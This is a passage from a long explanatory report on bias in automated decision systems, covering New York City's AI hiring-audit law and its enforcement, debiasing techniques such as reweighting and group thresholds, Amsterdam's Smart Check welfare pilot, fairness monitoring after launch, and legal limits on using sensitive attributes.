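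Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. A single violation can cost up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published audit that reveals a disparity could help applicants bring a discrimination case that costs far more. *Null Compliance* suggests most published ratios may look good because employers are free to withhold audits.

### What the published audits contain

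Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, from 44 reports. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had one. They could find a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year for tools still in use.

*Null Compliance* found that 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8, whereas Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below that threshold. Both findings can be true because a single report often contains many ratios. *Null Compliance* covered 386 ratios in 13 reports, or about 30 in each, so even 4% below the threshold would average about one per report.

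Many of these ratios also leave out a lot of people. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several, more applicants lacked this information than had it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change each group's selection rate:

lowest rate = selected / (known + missing)

highest rate = (selected + missing) / (known + missing)

Here "selected" and "known" count the group's members whose race or sex is on record, and "missing" counts everyone whose race or sex is not. Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 20 applicants did not state their race. If all 20 were Black and the tool rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 45 / 120 = 37.5% and the ratio would be 0.75. If the tool had instead selected all 20 of these Black applicants, the ratio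 would be 1.08.

By this method, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure was 28%. These percentages show how little the audits establish and should not be read as estimates of how often the tools discriminate.

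Some of the audit data had no clear connection to the employer. The rule lets auditors pool records from several employers, and an employer using a tool for the first time can rely entirely on other employers' records. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all about HireVue tools, seemed to share some results. Pooling can hide a disparity in a particular job, as it did at pymetrics. Auditors may use "test data" when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports did. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores usually produce similar rates for every group, whatever the actual tool does.

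### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about AI hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. DCWP found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The comparison leaves out companies that published nothing.

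DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. But few applicants know that a tool has scored them, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints.

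In a November warning to clients, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale says it expects more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has a larger budget and a new data-analysis division. The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The New York City Council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (*A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026).

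### Replies from employers and vendors

Some employers say their tools fall outside the legal definition, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Others objected to the burden of compliance before the rules took effect. In comments published on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital group NYU Langone wrote that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year. It argued that ten days' notice would prolong staff shortages and harm patients. The final rule kept the ten-day requirement but lets employers post the notice on their careers page, so a standing notice may avoid most of the delay.

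Another commenter defended the tools, writing that recruiters often glance at a CV for ten seconds and keep no record of why they rejected it, whereas a skills test leaves a score that somebody can check. This is a reasonable objection to auditing only the software, because an employer that abandons its tool no longer needs an audit, however biased its recruiters are. Some employers did step back from the tools, as Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports, and nobody knows whether their hiring became fairer.

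Vendors have sometimes claimed more than their audits support. Gerchick and colleagues quote one vendor as saying its audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. DirectEmployers, an employers' association, more cautiously tells members that they remain responsible for decisions made with a vendor's tool and that the vendor's overall figures are not enough.

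The vendor usually holds the model and training data, but Local Law 144 places duties only on employers, so most audits under the law never get beyond the first level of access. Courts may put more pressure on vendors. In a lawsuit against the software company Workday, a judge has ruled that it can count as an employer under federal discrimination law because it screens applicants for its clients, according to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

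### Rules elsewhere

Illinois regulates the effect of a tool instead of requiring a published audit. Since 1 January 2026, the state's civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions, but as of June the state had postponed the detailed rules for these notices (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

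A Connecticut law that takes effect on 1 October 2027 will require employers to tell applicants the tool's name, its purpose and what data it uses. The law doesn't require an audit, but courts may consider evidence that an employer tested for bias. This could give employers a better reason to look for problems than New York's law does, because testing may help them in court and they don't have to publish the results. But applicants and researchers may never see those results.

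The EU's Digital Services Act has required yearly independent audits since 2024, but only of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users. The AI Act provides for assessments of hiring and credit systems, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

### Who pays the auditor

Under New York's rule, an auditor can't work for the employer or vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop or use the tool. But the company that needs the audit still chooses and pays the auditor. Cen and Alur distinguish these hired auditors from third parties, such as regulators and journalists, whom the audited organisation does not hire.

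An auditor who depends on repeat business has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. One commenter on the New York rules warned that auditors might favour large clients, and asked the city to regulate the auditors as well. In American finance, a public board oversees the firms that audit companies' accounts. The Digital Services Act lets the same auditor serve a platform for at most ten consecutive years. A city could go further by assigning auditors itself and charging employers a fee.

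Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that graded tools on whether they "passed" various standards, even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. They found no published audit in which the auditor failed a tool. Readers can't tell whether this reflects favouritism or whether companies with failing results dropped the tool or kept the report to themselves.

Some auditors want the law to require more from audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) identifies problems with the data, groups and metrics the law prescribes. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds checks on how a company governs its system and assesses risks. Firms that sell audits benefit from longer ones, but researchers who don't sell audits have found many of the same gaps.

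Even an honest auditor can be misled by a test that never changes, because a developer can tune a system to pass a known test without making it fairer in use. A pass is stronger evidence of fairness when the developer could not predict the test exactly.

### Whether an audit can question a system's purpose

DCWP's "culture fit" example raises the more basic objection that the auditor calculates impact ratios for the score, but nobody asks whether an employer should reject people for not fitting its culture. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn of "bias laundering", in which a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target and then gains authority because the system passed an audit. For example, a score can be perfectly balanced across groups and still be used to carry out a harsh welfare policy.

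Ragnedda and Ruiu still see value in audits, but they want auditors to examine why an organisation chose AI, what would happen without it, who controls the system, who gains and who loses, and whether people can challenge a decision. For example, an agency might save money by making claimants spend hours correcting its mistakes. Ragnedda and Ruiu think existing impact assessments and purchasing rules could include these questions without a new regulator.

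An auditor can test some of this by comparing a system with the process it would replace. The comparison can show that the system is unnecessary because it does no better. Amsterdam wanted its model to outperform caseworkers, avoid bias, and help the city investigate fewer applicants while rejecting a larger share of those investigated. It compared early versions of the model with the caseworkers' selections, and shelved the project after a live pilot.

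An audit can't settle whether a city should investigate welfare applicants so closely. That is a decision for elected representatives, though an auditor can tell them how many honest people were investigated and what the investigations involved. Ragnedda and Ruiu also want the people affected to have a say in a system's objectives before anyone uses it. The AI Act encourages their participation in impact assessments only "where appropriate".

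## Changing the data, the model or the threshold

An organisation that finds bias in its system can change the training records, the way the model learns from them, or the way it uses the scores. Computer scientists call these pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. Which changes an organisation can make depends on which parts of the system it controls. A bank that buys scores from a vendor can move its own threshold, but only the vendor can change the records or the training.

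### Reweighting the training records

Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others during training. Suppose a city has records of 1,000 investigated benefit claims, 400 of them from people with a non-Western nationality. Investigators recorded a serious error in 240 of those 400 claims (60%) and in 260 of the other 600 (43%). A model trained on these records will tend to give higher risk scores to people who resemble the first group. To remove the link between nationality and recorded errors, the city gives each case this weight:

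w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

Each claim's weight is the share of claims that would have its nationality and result if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually have both. Non-Western claims make up 40% of the total, half of all claims contain an error, and 24% are non-Western claims with an error. A non-Western claim with an error therefore gets a weight of (0.4 × 0.5) / 0.24 = 0.83.

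| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, error | 240 | 0.83 | 200 |
| Non-Western, no error | 160 | 1.25 | 200 |
| Western, error | 260 | 1.15 | 300 |
| Western, no error | 340 | 0.88 | 300 |

After weighting, half the claims in each group contain an error. The city needs to know the nationality of everyone in the training records, but not of new claimants, because the finished model doesn't use nationality.

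The formula treats the whole gap as bias, which is right if investigators were simply harder on foreigners. But if the two groups really made errors at different rates, the weighted records understate one group's risk and overstate the other's. Testing the new model on the city's records won't show which is true, because the same investigators labelled the test cases. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a study of age discrimination in hiring by Sariola and colleagues, who equalised the base rates of different groups in the data. The resulting models looked fair on the usual measures, but a disparity of 10 percentage points remained once the researchers corrected the biased labels in the test data. In some conditions, the measured discrimination changed direction.

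Equal base rates in the training data also don't guarantee equal error rates in the model's decisions. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) searches for weights automatically instead of using a fixed formula, and reports that the benefit depends on which fairness measure the developer wants to improve.

### Removing or adjusting a proxy

Developers can also change the input variables. Deleting a proxy often leaves other proxies in place, as *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes, and it removes any information the variable provided about the outcome itself.

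Sharma suggests a middle course. The length of a person's credit history, for example, helps predict repayment but is also a proxy for age. If a lender counts every history longer than 15 years as 15, it can still distinguish two years from ten, but it can no longer tell a customer of 45 from one of 75. Sharma's "feature adjuster" does something similar for any numerical proxy:

adjusted value = original value + correction calculated from the person's other variables

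A second model learns the corrections by making this total as small as possible:

(proxy statistic)² + λ × average squared correction

The proxy statistic is a smoothed version of the one in Sharma's test, which is the largest share of group members in any region of the variable. The lender chooses λ, and a small λ allows large corrections, which hide more about group membership and usually reduce accuracy more. The lender needs the sensitive attribute, or an estimate of it, to train the adjuster, but not to apply the adjuster to new applicants.

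Sharma tried this on 2018 California census data, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. People recorded as "some other race alone" made up about 12% of the data but 29% of those without a high-school diploma, so the test flagged education as a proxy. Removing education cut the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887.

| Version of the education variable | Proxy statistic | AUC gain compared with removal |
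|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.294 | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 0.161 | 0.0079 |
| Blurred with strong random noise | 0.149 | −0.0004 |
| Removed | 0.114 | 0 |

The adjusted version kept more than three-quarters of the gain and nearly halved the proxy statistic. Random noise hid group membership about as well but eliminated the gain.

Education was a marginal case. Sharma flagged it by requiring evidence of strength 3. At strength 19, the level in his artificial tests, the threshold would have been about 0.72, and education would have passed without adjustment. A flexible enough income model may also be able to undo the correction. The correction depends only on the person's other variables, which the income model also uses, so the model could calculate the correction, subtract it and recover the original education level. Information about race would then survive in a combination of variables,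 and Sharma's test does not examine combinations. The correction also varies from person to person, so two applicants with identical schooling can end up with different values for education, which a lender would struggle to explain.

### Penalising disparity during training

Training normally means searching for the model with the fewest errors. A developer can instead have the computer minimise a sum:

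errors + penalty weight × gap between groups

Suppose three candidate models have these results. The last three columns give the sum for different penalty weights.

| Model | Errors | Gap in selection rates | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 12 points | 16.2 | 21.0 | 39.0 |
| B | 16% | 5 points | 16.5 | 18.5 | 26.0 |
| C | 20% | 0 points | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

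The computer picks A with a weight of 0.1, B with 0.5 and C with 2. With a constraint, the developer instead sets the largest acceptable gap, say five points, and the computer looks for the most accurate model within that limit, which here is B. Another variant, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict each person's sensitive attribute from the first model's output, and penalises the first model whenever the prediction is right.

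These methods need the attribute in the training records and full access to the training process, but they don't need a new applicant's attribute. They reduce only the gap that the developer wrote into the formula, and only for the groups named there. A model that meets a limit on its training records can still exceed it on new ones. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which correcting bias on one attribute increased it on another. In tests by Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, one constrained method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

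Few organisations can retrain a large language model, so researchers have tried editing its internal calculations, as Karvonen and Marks did for hiring. Such edits do not always carry over to another task. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) averaged out the signal for race inside Meta's LLaMA 3.2. In university admissions this cut the measured bias by about a third, but the model now accepted white applicants at a higher rate than Asian ones, whereas before the edit it had done the opposite. In hiring, none of the paper's methods worked on this model, and the representation of race found in one task was of little use in the other.

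### Setting thresholds by group

Leyla Demir's bank could keep its model and change the threshold for refusing a loan. Suppose that with a 20% threshold it refuses 25 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, and that ten of those 35 women score between 20% and 24%. If the bank raised the threshold for women to 24%, it would refuse 25 of every 100 in both groups. Leyla, who scored 23%, would get her loan, but a man with the same score would still be refused.

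The change would cost the bank little. If the ten women's scores average 22% and are accurate, the bank can expect 2.2 defaults among them. With a loss of €4,500 on each default and a profit of €1,125 on each repaid loan, it would lose about €1,125 on the ten loans. If the model overstates women's risk, the loans could make a profit.

A bank can do this with a score it bought, because it doesn't need access to the model. But it must know each applicant's sensitive attribute when it decides, so Leyla's bank couldn't set thresholds by ethnicity. The law also restricts separate thresholds in many settings. To equalise error rates instead of selection rates, the bank would also need past outcomes.

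Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one free tool for setting group thresholds to models in lending, criminal justice, education and other fields. In 14 combinations of model and dataset, the groups' selection rates originally differed by more than 20 percentage points, and the tool narrowed the gap in nine. In four combinations the gap was below five points to begin with, and the tool widened it in three. (Two of those three compared types of farm business, not groups of people.)

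Most of the failures with large gaps came from tiny groups. The test data for the COMPAS reoffending score, for instance, contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 records, the tool narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 combinations. In the remaining combination, the model had almost memorised its training records, so thresholds that suited those records did not suit new students, and the gap grew from 23.5 points to 36.3. When Narla chose the thresholds on records the model had not seen, the gap shrank to 0.7 points.

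The results for Lending Club, an American lending platform, were more worrying. One model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. The new thresholds brought this ratio to 0.97, close to the ideal of 1. But the model now flagged about 40% of borrowers at every income level, compared with under 4% before, although only 20% defaulted. An auditor who saw only the ratio would have recorded a success. Narla points out that some of the increase in flagging occurred because the tool also optimises a different kind of accuracy from the original model.

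The tool also decides some borderline cases at random, because mixing two thresholds can make rates exactly equal when a single threshold can't. Narla noticed this when identical runs gave different results. A refused applicant might reasonably object to being decided on at random.

### Accuracy costs and who bears them

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models, mostly on American census data, picked the most accurate one for each task without regard to fairness, and then set group thresholds to reduce the difference in error rates. At any given level of disparity, the adjusted models were at least as accurate as those from every pre-processing and in-processing method they tried. This contradicts the expectation of many developers, repeated in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), that building fairness into the training gives the best balance between fairness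 and accuracy.

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair. A fairness method often started from a better underlying model and only had to reach approximate equality, while the thresholds it was compared with enforced exact equality. To compare the methods fairly, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" each fairness-trained model by resetting its thresholds for maximum accuracy, which showed how good its scores were before any constraint.

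The evidence is strong for large tabular datasets when the goal is equal error rates, but the study did not cover text or images and did not test reweighting. The method that performed best needs the sensitive attribute for every decision, so a lender that can't collect or use ethnicity may have to correct its model at an earlier stage and accept a somewhat worse result.

The loss in accuracy varies widely. On records of law students, Narla's three models all reduced the gap in predicted bar-exam passes by 96% to 97%. Two lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy, and the third lost one. These figures also include the effect of the tool's different target. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) found that debiased models lost at most 2% of their accuracy. These models had fewer cases in which changing only a sensitive attribute changed the result, but the worst cases often became worse.

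An average loss doesn't show how the loss is divided between groups. Chen and colleagues compared eight correction methods, including reweighting, adversarial training and an adjustment for equal error rates, on 44 prediction tasks. Depending on the method, the share of the disadvantaged group given the favourable outcome rose substantially in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, while the advantaged group's share fell substantially in 31.3% to 62.5%. In earlier studies of image and language models, corrections had often made results worse for everyone.

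When an employer has ten vacancies, one applicant's gain has to be another's loss, but a bank can make more loans. Chen and colleagues applied the best method only to the disadvantaged group. This left most people's results unchanged and raised the overall selection rate by just one percentage point on average compared with applying it to everybody. That would suit a lender, but using different procedures for different groups raises the same legal problem as separate thresholds.

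### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used reweighting on a system that it then tested on live welfare applications. A caseworker in the city checks each application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to replace the caseworker's initial check.

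Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It also left out postcodes because they were likely proxies. It chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56 as worth investigating. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated, and a third decided on the benefit.

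The training labels came from about 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned from what staff had found suspicious. The city admitted that staff had applied the label subjectively. The training data also did not represent the beneficiary population. More than half of the training cases were labeled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all beneficiaries.

A council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but still wanted the project stopped. Its members argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was disproportionate.

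The city had to choose which kind of error to equalise. It chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with efficiency. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the first model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (flagged / everyone) | 53.04% | 34.58% |
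| False positive share (wrongly flagged / everyone) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged / all with nothing to investigate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged / all flagged) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47% of the Dutch ones actually counted as worth investigating. This difference is why the groups' false positive rates differ by a factor of 1.7 but their false positive shares differ by a factor of only 1.3. All these figures depend on the investigators' judgement. If investigators were too quick to find fault with foreigners, some of the flags counted as correct were mistakes, and non-Dutch applicants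 fared worse on every measure of error than the table shows.

The city tested this model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists re-examined the flagged files, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

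Developers then reweighted the training data by nationality, in the same directions as in the four-cell example above. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants with a real problem and more to those without one, and did the reverse for Western applicants. Most of the gap by nationality disappeared. In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The correction also widened the gap in the false discovery rate, as expected when base rates are unequal. Full-time parents, whom the first model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared relatively worse after the reweighting. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Lighthouse Reports describes some of these later results as false positive rates and others as shares, so they can't all be compared directly with the figures in the table.

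The live pilot ran in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports and from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications. It sent more people to investigators instead of fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The bias by nationality had also reversed, with a higher false positive share for Dutch applicants than for immigrants.

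The project's manager wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city's government, ended the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimates that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, who by its own analysis had been wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the earlier claim that it treats most groups more equally than the existing process.

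### Possible causes of the reversal

Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. The training data contained a much higher proportion of problem cases than the real world, so the threshold was probably too low. That would explain the excess of wrongly flagged people, which a higher threshold would have reduced, but not why the mistakes fell on women and Dutch applicants.

Chance may have contributed to the difference between men and women. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 18% of the men and 22% of the women, z would be about 2.0, just above the usual cutoff for statistical significance of 1.96. The real numbers may give stronger or weaker evidence of a difference.

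The reweighting may also have overcorrected. If part of the original gap between nationalities was real, the weights would have made the model underestimate the risk of non-Western applicants and overestimate that of Western ones. But the reweighted model had looked balanced in earlier tests, so something else must have differed in the pilot. Perhaps different people applied in 2023, or investigators judged files differently once their findings had consequences. The pilot's errors fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' errors, which is suggestive but could equally be a coincidence.

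Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality guarantees nothing for narrower groups, such as migrant women. To find the cause, the city would have needed results for such combinations, but dividing 1,600 applications by gender, nationality and outcome leaves few in each group.

### What to monitor after launch

A system's fairness can change while the model stays the same. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines what happens when a group's base rate changes but people with a given outcome otherwise look the same as before. It proves that some fairness criteria then hold exactly while others can drift. Suppose 20% of group A and 20% of group B default on loans, and a model flags 60% of defaulters and 10% of repayers in each group. If a factory closes and group A's default rate doubles to 40%, the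 model still flags the same shares of defaulters and repayers in both groups, but it now flags 30% of group A overall, compared with 20% of group B.

| | Both groups before, and B afterwards | Group A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 20% | 30% |
| False positive share | 8% | 6% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 20% |

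If a group's base rate changed, a lender that had equalised error rates would still meet its goal, but one that had equalised the false positive share, as Amsterdam did, would find a new gap without having changed anything. Staff therefore have to monitor each group's base rate as well as the chosen measure to tell whether the model or the population has changed.

Cook County, Illinois, had long overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, which raised property taxes on the cheap homes. The county introduced a machine-learning system in Chicago in 2021, in the northern suburbs in 2022 and in the southern suburbs in 2023. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) estimates that the system removed about half of the distortion in Chicago (with p-values of 0.03 to 0.08 in the preferred tests) and made no detectable difference in either set of suburbs.

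The old valuations were already fairly accurate in the northern suburbs, and in the southern suburbs uneven price growth had reduced the overvaluation of cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Suppose the county values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $360,000, or 120% and 90% of their prices. If the cheap home's price then rises by half and the expensive one's by a quarter, the same valuations are 80% and 72% of the new prices. The cheap home's relative overvaluation falls from a third to a ninth, although neither valuation has changed. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The boom then stalled just as the new system was introduced, so its valuations were too high where prices had risen fastest.

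Liu concludes that auditors should respond to market movements instead of waiting for a fixed date. For a lender, the equivalent signal might be a rise in unemployment that affects one group more than another.

Updating a model doesn't reliably restore fairness either. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on operations at American veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They tested the models every quarter until 2023, on more than 1.5 million further operations. They left one set of models unchanged and recalibrated the other whenever its predictions drifted for patients as a whole.

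Without updates, the pneumonia model became less accurate for everyone, but it lost more accuracy for Black patients than for white patients. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. For readmission, recalibration returned the accuracy gap between women and men to roughly its original size. The calibration gap between the sexes in the pneumonia model narrowed without updates, but only because the estimates for men got worse. Recalibration corrected the men's estimates, which left a wider gap than in the model that was not updated. An organisation that tracked only gaps would have preferred the deteriorating model, so organisations should record each group's results as well as the difference between them.

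Separate corrections for each group can work better. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) recalibrated credit scores by group as conditions changed, which reduced the gap in selection rates by about 2.6 percentage points and left AUC unchanged. However, the recession in the data was partly simulated, and the method needs up-to-date records of the sensitive attribute.

Staff also need a rule for when a change is large enough to matter. Narla uses a running total, a method that engineers call CUSUM:

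new total = previous total + current gap − 11 points (or zero, if the result is negative)

The monitor keeps a running total of how far each month's gap exceeds 11 points, which is an acceptable gap of 10 plus one point of slack. It sends an alert when the total passes 10. If the monthly gaps are 13, 14, 15 and 16 points, the totals are 2, 5, 9 and 14, and the alert comes in the fourth month. A monitor that judged each month separately might miss the trend because no single month looks dramatic. Narla tried this only on simulated drift. Nine of the 21 corrected models triggered an alert almost immediately because the correction had never brought their gap below 10 points.

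Leyla's bank could calculate selection rates by gender every month. Measuring error rates would take up to two years, so in the meantime it could watch for early missed payments and for changes in each group's scores. It should also track when loan officers override the model, because their overrides could undo a correction to it.

Whether organisations do this work seems to depend heavily on who checks it. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews, reports that American lenders have run fairness programmes for decades but vary widely in how they test their models and look for fairer ones. Lenders did this work mainly because regulators might examine them.

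## Legal limits on using sensitive attributes to correct a system

Leyla Demir's bank refuses more women than men, and it could face a discrimination claim whether or not it corrects the gap. If it keeps a model that ignores gender, a refused woman can claim indirect discrimination. If it raises the refusal threshold for women from 20% to 24%, a man who scores 23% can claim direct discrimination, because a woman with his score would have got the loan. Direct discrimination is usually harder to defend, so a cautious bank has a reason not to correct the gap. The risk depends largely on whether the bank uses gender to measure its results, train its model or decide on applications.

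### Measuring, training and deciding

A bank that uses gender only to compare refusal rates treats no applicant differently. Claims of indirect discrimination depend on such comparisons, although European data-protection law limits which attributes a bank may record. Companies worry more that a test may later be used as evidence against them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit over hiring software, a magistrate judge ruled on 29 May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that Workday's attorneys had curated the data, that the tests were used for legal advice, and that Workday had not given the data to a regulator. They advise other companies to put lawyers in charge of testing. Doing so makes testing safer for companies, but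 it prevents rejected applicants from seeing the results.

The bank could also use gender in training, for example to reweight past loans, and leave it out when scoring applicants. A man and a woman with otherwise identical data would then get the same score. That makes direct discrimination harder to argue, but the bank would still have altered the model because of gender. The DOJ Office of Legal Counsel argued in June 2026 that even a neutral practice is intentional discrimination if an employer adopts it to change the racial balance.

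The main example of these legal limits is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, since the city had no "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose such a claim. Under the same judgment, employers may still consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Correcting a model before anyone applies is more like designing a test than throwing out results, although American courts have not settled how far that comparison holds.

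Leaving the attribute out of decisions can also make a correction less precise. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show that a model trained to equalise results without using gender in its decisions can use proxies for gender instead. Such a model might add points for long hair, which would help a long-haired man but not a short-haired woman.

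Separate thresholds for different groups carry the most legal risk. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Federal credit rules bar lenders from using race or sex to assess creditworthiness.

The limits are looser for disability. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, people without a disability can't sue over better treatment given to a disabled person, and Britain's *Equality Act 2010* also allows more favourable treatment of disabled people. A British bank could therefore disregard employment gaps caused by an applicant's disability and still count other gaps.

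### The American disparate-impact test

In employment, a disparate-impact case under Title VII does not require proof of intent. The applicant has to prove that a particular practice causes the disparity. If the employer then proves that the practice is job-related and necessary, the applicant can still win by proving that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

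Singling out one practice is difficult with software. Swisher points out in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* that a model may use a hundred features, none of which causes the disparity alone. Title VII partly addresses this problem by letting applicants challenge a decision process as a whole if they show that its parts can't be separated.

Swisher would go further by having lawmakers presume discrimination whenever a system's classifications share too much mutual information with a protected characteristic. In the earlier examples, a rule refusing everyone in District X shares 0.28 bits with ethnicity, while one refusing all low earners shares 0.03. But a fixed threshold would fail to protect small groups. If a group makes up 3% of applicants, a system that refused all of them and nobody else would share only 0.19 bits with group membership, less than the District X rule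 shares with ethnicity.

Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped using the disparate impact doctrine. Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, directed agencies to remove it from their guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC stopped investigating on this basis. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee on the commission, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

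The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 does not bind courts, but if they followed it, private cases would also be harder to win. Courts would accept any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose, and would presume that some practices, such as aptitude tests, are job-related. An applicant who proposed an alternative would have to prove that it was as good in every respect, including cost, and would lose if that was reasonably debatable. The opinion does not cover age discrimination, which falls under a separate statute and, in the office's view, does not raise the same constitutional problems.

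An employer avoids liability by adopting an equally good alternative that has less racial impact, but the office regards changing the racial balance as a discriminatory purpose. Under the office's argument, an employer that switches in order to change that balance could be accused of one violation while trying to avoid another.

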